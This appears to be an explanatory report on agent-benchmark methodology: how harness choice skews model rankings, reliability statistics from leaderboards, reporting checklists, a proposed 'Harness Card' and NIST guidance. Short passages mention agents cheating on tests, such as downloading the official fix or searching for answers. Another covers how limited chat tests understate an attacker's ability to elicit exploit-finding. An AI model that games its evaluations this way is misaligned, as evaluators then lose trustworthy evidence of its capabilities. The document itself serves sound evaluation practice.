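A ranking of complete systems has a different formula, because a good match between model and harness is now part of what the buyer wants to find. With H for the variance between harnesses and HT for how far harnesses differ in which tasks suit them,

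system reliability = (M + H + MH) / (M + H + MH + (MT + HT + R)/t)

If H is 1 and HT is 2, then 100 tasks give 3/3.07, or about 0.98. The same kind of data can therefore be used to rank systems almost perfectly, but it ranks models rather badly. This is because the interaction counts as signal when ranking systems but as error when ranking models. Adding tasks also reduces all of the error in ranking systems.

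### What Hardy and colleagues found

The real leaderboards follow the same pattern. The table gives median estimates for the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and shows how many of the possible model-harness pairs had been tested.

| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 56 of 102 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 37 of 51 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
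| ScienceAgentBench | 25 of 38 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | 42 of 69 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 26 of 48 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | 14 of 26 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | 34 of 42 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 30 of 36 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 23 of 26 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Reliability ranges from 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models. By the same bell-curve conversion, 92% to 97% of pairs of systems would be ranked in the right order, compared with 63% to 87% of pairs of models. Using unlimited tasks would raise any of the reliability figures for models by at most 0.10.

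Hardy and colleagues' published variance shares fit these figures if each ranking uses only one harness. Under that assumption, the formula predicts that testing every model in four harnesses would raise the ceiling from 0.33 to about 0.66 on GAIA and from 0.15 to about 0.42 on Online-Mind2Web.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how far two harnesses agree about the models when both use the same tasks:

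agreement = (M + MT/t) / (M + MT/t + MH + R/t)

The MT term is now in the numerator, because a model that happens to suit the chosen tasks benefits in both harnesses. Agreement was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, at 0.15, and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.85. At these values, two harnesses would order a random pair of models the same way about 55% of the time on Online-Mind2Web, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and about 82% of the time on CORE-Bench Hard.

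The 95% intervals are very wide, running from 0.004 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard. These two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the benchmarks is probably real. Most of the other benchmarks fall between them, and the intervals are too wide to rank them firmly.

Combining benchmarks also makes rankings more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.75 for a ranking across all nine benchmarks, compared with 0.44 for a ranking from one benchmark with the same total number of tasks. A harness that suits a model on one benchmark often doesn't suit it on another, so some of the advantage a model gets from its harness averages out. In the combined analysis, the benchmark-specific part of the interaction between model and harness had a variance of about 0.30, and the part that persisted across benchmarks had a variance of about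 0.13, though both estimates are rough. Li and colleagues similarly found that the best harness changed between benchmarks for four of their five models.

Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost roughly $8,100, with a projected reliability of 0.71.

To check the method, the group compared its adjusted model ranking with four outside benchmarks. The adjusted ranking put about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the outside results, compared with about 73% for a ranking by simple average score. However, three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, and the improvement on each benchmark could be due to chance.

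### A harness that lifts every model

The formula for ranking models omits H, the variance between harnesses, because a harness that raises every model's score equally doesn't change their order. If model A scores 52% and model B 45%, a better harness that adds 8 points to both leaves A ahead by 7. But if a developer's safety policy requires extra precautions for any model that scores above 50%, B now needs them, because the better harness raised its score to 53%.

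H and the difficulty of the chosen tasks must therefore both count as error in absolute scores. In the earlier example with one harness and 100 tasks, if H is 1, HT is 2 and the variance in task difficulty is 5, reliability is 0.49 for the ranking but 0.32 for the scores. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and close to useless on several. They advise against interpreting a model's absolute score in this dataset.

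If a harness raises every model's score by the same amount, the increase cancels out of a comparison only when the models share the same harnesses. If an evaluator runs model A only in the better harness and model B only in the other, A appears to lead by 15 points, and more than half of that lead comes from the harness.

### Too few harnesses and many missing pairs

The leaderboard data have many such gaps. Each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on a single benchmark. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models and two harnesses produced 14 tested pairs, so only one model ran in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of 24 models ran in both. One or two models can't show much about how harness effects vary between models, so the figures for these benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions.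 Results from other benchmarks can fill some of the gaps in the combined analysis, but not in the estimates for a single benchmark.

The method also treats the harnesses as a random sample from a larger population, which they clearly aren't. For most benchmarks, the leaderboard pairs a general-purpose harness with one built specifically for that benchmark. This contrast could easily exaggerate how much a ranking would change between two ordinary coding harnesses. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, for example, performed almost equally on average in Liu and Han's tests.

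Two of the benchmarks have their own problems. The τ-bench Airline data include the few-shot agent that the leaderboard's team had dropped as contaminated. On SciCode, every model scored below 10%. Even the best model solved about six of the 65 tasks, so the reliability of 0.81 reflects differences of only a handful of tasks between models.

Reliability also falls on the same benchmark when the models perform similarly. If M in the example were 0.25 instead of 1, one harness and 100 tasks would give a reliability of 0.19 instead of 0.49. A benchmark that reliably separates old models from new ones may therefore be unable to rank the three best current models. Hardy and colleagues count each reasoning setting as a separate model, so their 54 "models" include weak settings that make M larger than it would be among the best systems.

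Even a complete grid gives an imprecise estimate if it is small. Gringras applied the same theory to a complete grid of five models, four setups and four safety benchmarks, and estimated a reliability of 0.25 with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The practical remedy is to test more combinations and repeat each test. *When Agents Fail* (2026) includes complete grids of four models and four harnesses for four benchmarks, with four attempts at each task. The repeated attempts make it possible to separate chance variation between attempts from a real mismatch between a model, a harness and a task, which Hardy and colleagues had to count together as noise.

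### Whether a common harness is fair

Many evaluators avoid the problem by running every model in the same harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends this for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most that current AI can do.

One objection to ranking models in a common harness is that some may have had less training with it than others. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness." A plain command-line harness therefore tests such a model with tools it has had less training with.

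The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, has published figures that show what is at stake. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses Terminus-2, a harness with only a command line, for every model "to ensure a fair comparison". CAIS also ran three GPT models in Codex as a check:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex, run by CAIS | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
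| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

CAIS compared its Terminus-2 scores for Claude models with those Anthropic reports. In CAIS's tests, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above Anthropic's 53.4%, and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, almost the same as Anthropic's 51.6%.

With Terminus-2 as the common harness, Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the developers' figures. The developers' figures may come from different machines and less secure copies of the tasks, so the best comparison is probably between each model's better result in CAIS's tests, where Opus leads by 2 points. Terminus-2 lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 4 points and the two smaller GPT models' scores by 12 to 15, while the Claude models scored about as well as Anthropic reports, or better.

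Training is a plausible cause, and some experimental evidence supports this. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained small models on simulated household chores. Models did better when they were trained with a more informative harness than when it was added after training. The group then merged the 13 tools into five with a different call format, and the models trained in the most basic harness did drastically worse. Those trained with more guidance adapted well, so training in a good harness doesn't necessarily make a model dependent on it. However, the better harnesses also listed the valid tools at every step, and real coding agents rarely get that help.

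Early results from training a model in several harnesses are weak. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained a small model on runs from four harnesses. Its average score in those harnesses rose by less than a point, while the gap between the best and worst harness was 7 points. Its score didn't improve significantly in a fifth harness that wasn't used in training. The model solved only about 6% of the tasks, so a stronger one might well learn more.

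Le and colleagues also mention that Kimi K3's developer varied the harness during training. But in Li and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 was the only model whose best harness was the same on all three benchmarks. That harness, openJiuwen, beat the next best by 6 to 11 points. Some of that lead came from connection errors in other harnesses, but Kimi K3's performance evidently still depended on the harness despite the varied training.

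If training in the developer's harness matters a great deal, models should do best there. Li and colleagues conclude that they don't reliably do so, and METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex found no advantage either. But Li and colleagues compare the developer's harness with the best of four alternatives, chosen after seeing the scores, which is a demanding standard. An evaluator who picks a common harness in advance can expect something closer to the average of the four:

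| Model and benchmark | Developer's harness | Average of four others | Best of four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 |

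The developer's harness beats the average of the other harnesses in five of the six rows, by 5 to 8 points for Claude and about 2 for GPT. On TUA-Bench, a set of general computer tasks, Claude leads by 5 points when each model runs in its developer's harness, but GPT leads by 2 on the average of the other harnesses. With one run per task, the smaller differences could be noise.

A common harness put the GPT models at a disadvantage in CAIS's tests and Claude at a disadvantage in these results. It doesn't consistently favour either company, so an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to the scores of one company's models. The effect also varies by task. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can improve a harness, models did better in a shared harness in 11 of 20 comparisons and in the developer's own harness in the other 9, but both GPT models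 did much better in Codex on GAIA.

Whether a common harness is fair depends on what the score is for. It is fair for a company that plans to put several models into its own software, because the company will also use one harness for all of them, and a model that fits that harness badly will do badly. If the aim is to learn what each model can do at its best, a common harness is unfair to the models that suit it least. Testing each model in its developer's own harness avoids this, but the score then includes the developer's engineering, and a company could gain several places by improving its harness without changing the model.

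Some evaluators are looking for a compromise. *EvoX* (2026) proposes a "fairness contract" that fixes the outside conditions of a test but lets each harness work in its own way. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) suggests that benchmarks offer either a track with one locked harness or a track that crosses many models with many harnesses. It warns that locking the harness slows work on better ones, and that requiring only disclosure may still let developers choose the harness that makes their model look best. The crossed track deals with both problems but needs many more runs. Testing ten models in four harnesses takes four times as many runs as testing them in one.

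## What an evaluation report should state

An evaluator needs to know what claim a score should support before choosing a harness, because a good test of one claim can be a poor test of another. Four claims come up most often:

| Claim | Setup that supports it | Misreading to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this at its best | A harness adapted to the model, strong tools, a large budget and several attempts | Taking the best result so far as the model's limit, or as its normal performance |
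| The product does this for its users | The product itself on its usual settings, with typical users and their own requests | Quoting an API or agent score as the users' success rate |
| Model A is better than model B | Both models in the same two or more harnesses, with repeated runs on the same tasks | Comparing the figures that two developers published for their own models |
| People can leave this work unattended | The exact system, with its real permissions and nobody watching, repeated on the same jobs | Treating a high average or a long time horizon as a reason to stop checking |

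A single score rarely supports more than one of these. If the date-library agent gets ten attempts and the evaluator keeps the best patch, the result is reasonable evidence of what the model can do but poor evidence about unattended work, because in ordinary use nobody may know which of the ten patches to keep.

Comparing models requires more than one harness, because Hardy and colleagues' estimates suggest that a leaderboard can rank models badly even when it ranks systems very reliably. An evaluator who can run only one harness can still report that model A beat model B in that harness.

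Claims that an agent can work unattended need the most evidence beyond average accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but inadequate to work alone. Much depends on whether the agent can recognise its own failures. If it fails 10 jobs in 100 and flags eight of them, a person who checks only those eight will miss two failures. If it flags none, the person has to check all 100 jobs to find the 10 that failed.

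Repeated runs also distinguish systems that score the same in a single run. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100, and another has a 70% chance on every task. Both average 70%, but over five attempts at each task, the first solves 70 tasks every time and the second solves only about 17 every time. A company could use the first agent safely by not giving it the other 30 tasks.

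The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that most agents could not predict which tasks they would fail. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Newer models may well differ, so evaluators should measure their reliability directly instead of inferring it from accuracy.

### Weak chat results and dangerous capabilities

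Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a company's software. They paste some of the code into a chat product, ask 20 times with the tools off, and never get a working attack. This is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it couldn't run the program or test an idea, and the product may have sent the requests to a weaker model. Any refusals among the 20 replies show that a safeguard worked, which is a different finding from inability.

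An attacker can call the API, build a harness and use far more tokens. Better elicitation can greatly change the result even on ordinary tasks. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

Twenty attempts are also too few to rule out a rare success. If attempts are independent and each has a 2% chance of working, all 20 will fail about two times in three. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. This matters most for tasks such as hacking, where the attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked.

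A success in the chat product would be much stronger evidence than a failure, unless the user supplied the crucial step. To make a failure more informative, the evaluator should give the model suitable tools, count refusals separately and raise the budget until the score stops rising. Even then, the result applies only to the harnesses and budgets tested.

Some claims about a model's danger are also claims about what people could do with its help. NIST and Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, one aim was to study how much a model could help a novice, and the best models were about 67% accurate. Accuracy on the questions is useful evidence of what a model knows, but measuring how much it helps would require novices to attempt the work with and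 without it.

### Strong agent results and ordinary users

A strong agent result can be just as misleading about how well a chat product works for its users. Suppose an agent system repairs 85% of bugs at the highest reasoning effort, with the whole repository, a working test suite and an hour for each task. Someone with a free account pastes one function into the chat product and gets a single reply from a smaller default model. This user has no test to run and may not have described the bug correctly.

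Wang and colleagues found that chat products scored 3.4 points below the API on average, even on identical short questions with the tools mostly off. Differences in the default model, the tools and the user's skill can easily have larger effects, but they don't all lower the result. A user who knows the code can correct the model and finish a job that the agent would have failed. Subtracting a fixed amount from the 85% therefore can't give a user's success rate, and anyone who wants that rate has to test the product with users.

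### What to report, and why

At a minimum, the items marked "yes" below should appear next to the score, because they identify the system and what counted as success. The other items can go in a linked document.

| Item | Minimum | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Access route (product and subscription, or API and provider) and test dates | Yes | Providers can change a product without changing its name |
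| Exact model version and reasoning effort | Yes | One name can cover several versions, and lower effort can cost more than an older model |
| Harness, its version and any changes to it | Yes | Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in one harness and 78% in another on CORE-Bench before regrading |
| Tools and network access | Yes | An agent with internet access may be able to download the official repair |
| Human involvement, including help before the run | Yes | A person who points to the right file has done part of the task |
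| Limits on tokens, turns and time | Yes | A run that was slowly succeeding can score the same as one that was stuck |
| Processor, memory and container image | No | In Anthropic's experiment, memory limits alone moved a score by 6 points |
| Attempts per task and how they were combined | Yes | The best of five attempts is a different measure from the average of five |
| Grading method and checks for cheating | Yes | Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer are different standards |
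| Excluded tasks and runs | No | Exclusions can create or hide a difference between systems |
| Cost per attempt and per solved task | No | Systems with equal scores can have very different costs |
| Uncertainty, and what it covers | No | A lead of a few points may be chance |

A token limit is ambiguous unless the report explains how repeated input counts toward it. For the example harness that starts with 7,000 tokens and adds 700 per turn, a limit of 500,000 input tokens allows 29 turns if all input counts in full, but 110 if each input token counts as a tenth of a token.

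A report should state the number of attempts per task and the rule for combining them into a score. If a system has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, then in five independent attempts it will solve about 97% of tasks at least once but only 3% all five times, and its average success rate will be 50%. Without the rule, readers can't tell which of these figures was reported.

The name of a container image may also be too vague, because someone can later put different contents under the same name. A digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents, identifies the exact image. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that some of the benchmarks it audited came with instructions for a Docker container but no digest.

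Starace's experiment on GAIA is a good model for reporting exclusions. It completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs. The paper gives results with the crashed runs counted as failures, with those runs excluded, and on only the questions that every system completed. Excluding the crashed runs widened the gap between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, but shrank it from 13 points to 3 on the easier ones. A reader who saw only one of these versions could have reached a quite different conclusion about how much the harness matters.

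Grading errors can distort some measures more than others. The Princeton researchers found that τ-bench's answer key marked some correct answers as incorrect, so an agent that was confident in one of those answers would look overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent's predictions of its own success looked better.

To catch cheating, NIST recommends reading the records of runs, closing loopholes in the tasks, and standardising what each benchmark allows agents to do. Standard rules help with borderline cases. If the rules don't mention the web, one evaluator may count a search for the answer as cheating and another as good research.

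A report should state what each uncertainty interval covers. Some intervals show how much the score would vary if the system tried the same tasks again, and wider ones also allow for a different choice of similar tasks. NIST tested statistical models for producing the wider intervals on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that they could also estimate each task's difficulty. Neither kind of interval covers a change of harness unless the evaluator tested more than one.

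### A headline rewritten

Take an invented headline: "AI now does 71% of programmers' work without help." A complete statement of the result behind it might be:

> Between 3 and 7 November 2026, Model X (version 2026-10-15, high reasoning effort, accessed through its developer's API) attempted 200 bug repairs in open-source Python projects, three times each. It ran in Harness Y 2.3 with a command line, no internet access and 8 GB of memory, and had no human help beyond the original bug reports. Each attempt could use 60 minutes and 2 million tokens, counting repeated input in full. Across all attempts, 71% of its patches passed the projects' tests (95% interval for similar tasks: 65% to 77%). People read the records of all passing runs and found no cheating. The evaluators excluded two further tasks because their tests would not run; counting those as failures gives 70%. The average attempt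 cost $1.10, or about $1.55 per success.

A news story doesn't need all of this. It could say "An AI agent working alone passed the tests on 71% of 200 bug repairs", which is hardly longer than the original and removes the worst error. The test didn't measure other parts of a programmer's job, such as deciding what to build, reviewing colleagues' work and talking to users.

### How much published papers disclose

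*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives a similar invented example. A study tests only GPT-4o mini, with reasoning off and no tools or web search. Its abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a news story shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

They then measured how often real papers leave out such details. From 112,303 search results, they found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They could analyse the full text of 4,766.

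| Detail | Share of full-text papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Reasoning on or off, for models with that setting | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Tool use, for models that can use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.18% |

The last figure is 36 papers out of 3,052. Reporting rose from 0.6% of papers published in 2023 to 3% of those from early 2026. Test dates appeared in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of coding papers. By the audit's estimate, slightly over half of all abstracts contained a conclusion about AI in general instead of the models tested.

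These figures measure what the papers disclose, so they may make the tests look worse than they were. A researcher who asked a model multiple-choice questions may have seen no need to say that the model had no tools. The full-text sample also contains more medical and education papers than the whole collection. A language model extracted the details, and two people checked a much smaller set of its judgements about the abstracts.

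Missing details also make the audit's best-known result uncertain. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best available at the time, on an index where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. For papers without a test date, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the estimate to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

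When a paper names only a chat product, readers can't tell which model answered the questions. In 810 papers from 2025, the best model appeared to be GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 named such a model. Most of the rest wrote just "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01.

VERSIO-AI, a proposed 13-item checklist, has three items that journals would require: the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and the kind of claim the paper makes, such as a claim about the best available AI or about a cheaper model. Reporting these would take about two sentences. A separate version of the checklist instead requires the model version and the test date, and the conflict between the two versions remains unresolved. Either set of requirements would be a big improvement for papers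 based on a model's answers to questions, but neither is enough for an agent test, because the harness is among the optional items.

Leaderboard labels have a similar problem. More than half of the SWE-bench Verified entries that Liu and colleagues examined had no single usable model name. A model name alone is also not enough, because Claude Opus 5's results in OpenHands and Pi were so different that a leaderboard should list the two combinations as separate systems.

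### The case for a harness card

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that readers can't use scores on long tasks to compare models unless they know the harness. Its central claim is that when models have similar ability, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model.

To test this, the researchers ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness kept the whole record in the context and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one shortened the record, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

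| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness while keeping the same model moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved them by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

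That ratio depends heavily on the researchers' choice of models within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that differed in many ways at once. Comparing a weak model with a strong one in two similar harnesses would probably have given the opposite result. Liu and Han found that swapping between three established harnesses usually changed no more outcomes than a rerun. The paper that reports the 7.8 ratio limits its claim to similar models and does not present the ratio as a general figure.

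It also reports six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, and six is the maximum possible with three models and three harnesses. But GPT-5.4 trailed Kimi K2.6 in the improved harness by one success in 200 attempts. If GPT-5.4 had succeeded two more times, there would have been only four reversals.

The paper's practical proposal is a "Harness Card" with seven parts:

- **Execution:** the machine environment, network access, and limits on steps and time.
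- **Tools:** the list of tools, their format and how errors reach the model.
- **Context:** how much text the model sees, and how the harness shortens or retrieves old material.
- **Scheduling:** the loop, retries and the rule for stopping.
- **Observability:** which records the harness keeps.
- **Verification:** any checks on the model's output before it counts as final.
- **Governance:** permissions, and the points where a person must approve an action.

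For comparisons, the paper recommends testing at least two models in two harnesses, with everything else fixed. This is the smallest design that can show whether a harness helps one model more than another.

The card describes a harness in more detail than the twelve-item list above, but a report also needs the model version, the test date, the attempts and the exclusions. Details are easy to omit, even in the paper's own experiment. It reports the task selection, limits, costs and dozens of harness settings, but not the machines' memory or whether the agents could reach the internet, which the card requires.

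The paper also calls its two sets of results "final runs" without giving the number of earlier runs. The two runs differ by at most one task in all nine combinations, although differences of a few tasks would be normal on this benchmark. Reporting any discarded runs would help readers judge whether the systems were that repeatable.

### Objections to disclosure

The paper answers four objections. One is that better models will manage their own context and recover from their own mistakes, so the harness will stop mattering. The paper replies that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. This shows developers still find them useful, but it doesn't measure their effect on scores. Claude Opus 5.5 had nearly equal results in Liu and Han's three harnesses, which suggests the effect can be small for a strong model, at least on tasks it mostly solves.

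Another objection is that everyone could use the same harness. According to the paper, this is a valid way to compare models, but any common harness will suit some of them better, so readers would still need to know which one was used.

Critics might also accept that harnesses affect scores but doubt that they change the models' ranking. The paper cites the reversals in its own experiment and a case on SWE-bench Pro, where adding a search tool put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. The SWE-bench Pro case is weak evidence because the tool reportedly added 2.1 to 2.2 points to every model, so it could hardly change the ranking unless the two models were almost tied or only one of them had the tool. Li and colleagues' results for Claude and GPT-6 Astra are much better evidence.

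The last objection is that separating the model from the harness is artificial because customers use them together. The paper agrees that a buyer should judge the whole system. But a ranking of models has to separate the two, because readers will use its scores to predict how each model does elsewhere.

Companies may want to protect trade secrets. They can list a harness's tools, limits and stopping rule without publishing its code or exact prompts, and an outside evaluator could inspect the rest in confidence. This leaves the public with some uncertainty, but far less than a report that names only the model.

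Cost is little reason not to disclose the settings, because the evaluator has already chosen them and only has to write them down. Testing more combinations costs more. The nine-cell experiment cost about $216, which most laboratories could afford, but covering many benchmarks costs far more. An evaluator who can't pay to test a second harness can limit the claim to the one tested.

Tuning to the test is harder to deal with, because a developer can try 20 harnesses, publish the best score and still fully disclose the winning harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* leaves this as an open question. A partial remedy is to choose the harness on separate practice tasks, as METR does, and report how many versions the team tried. The report should also state how much effort went into tuning the harness for each model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks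 tuning harnesses for two models in its original time-horizon study and less on the others, which could have favoured those two.

### Official guidance

US guidance addresses many of the same topics but is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft applies to language models and agent systems, and its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results.

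Under the draft described in the Princeton comment, evaluators should document the test's settings, consider publishing results for each task as well as the average, and qualify their claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary, adds that evaluators should record reasoning effort and temperature (a setting for randomness), and gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of an agent's budget limit.

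Princeton's researchers wanted NIST to go further on autonomous work and recommended several runs per task, tests with reworded instructions and simulated faults, and reports on the worst failures as well as the average. They also asked for transcripts to be required for judging an agent's safety. In their own work on τ-bench, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

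Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), describes a four-stage method that starts from an organisation's objectives and builds a set of tests around them. This suits a company that wants to know whether an agent can handle its refunds, which a general benchmark may not show.

There is less international guidance on agents. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government evaluators, excludes agent evaluations from its scope but notes that many of its practices apply to them. It lists harness design, the setup of the test machine, and reliability as extra difficulties, and refers readers to the NIST draft, an example protocol from METR, and the Princeton group's research. Those sources offer plenty of advice on what to disclose, but following NIST's is still optional.
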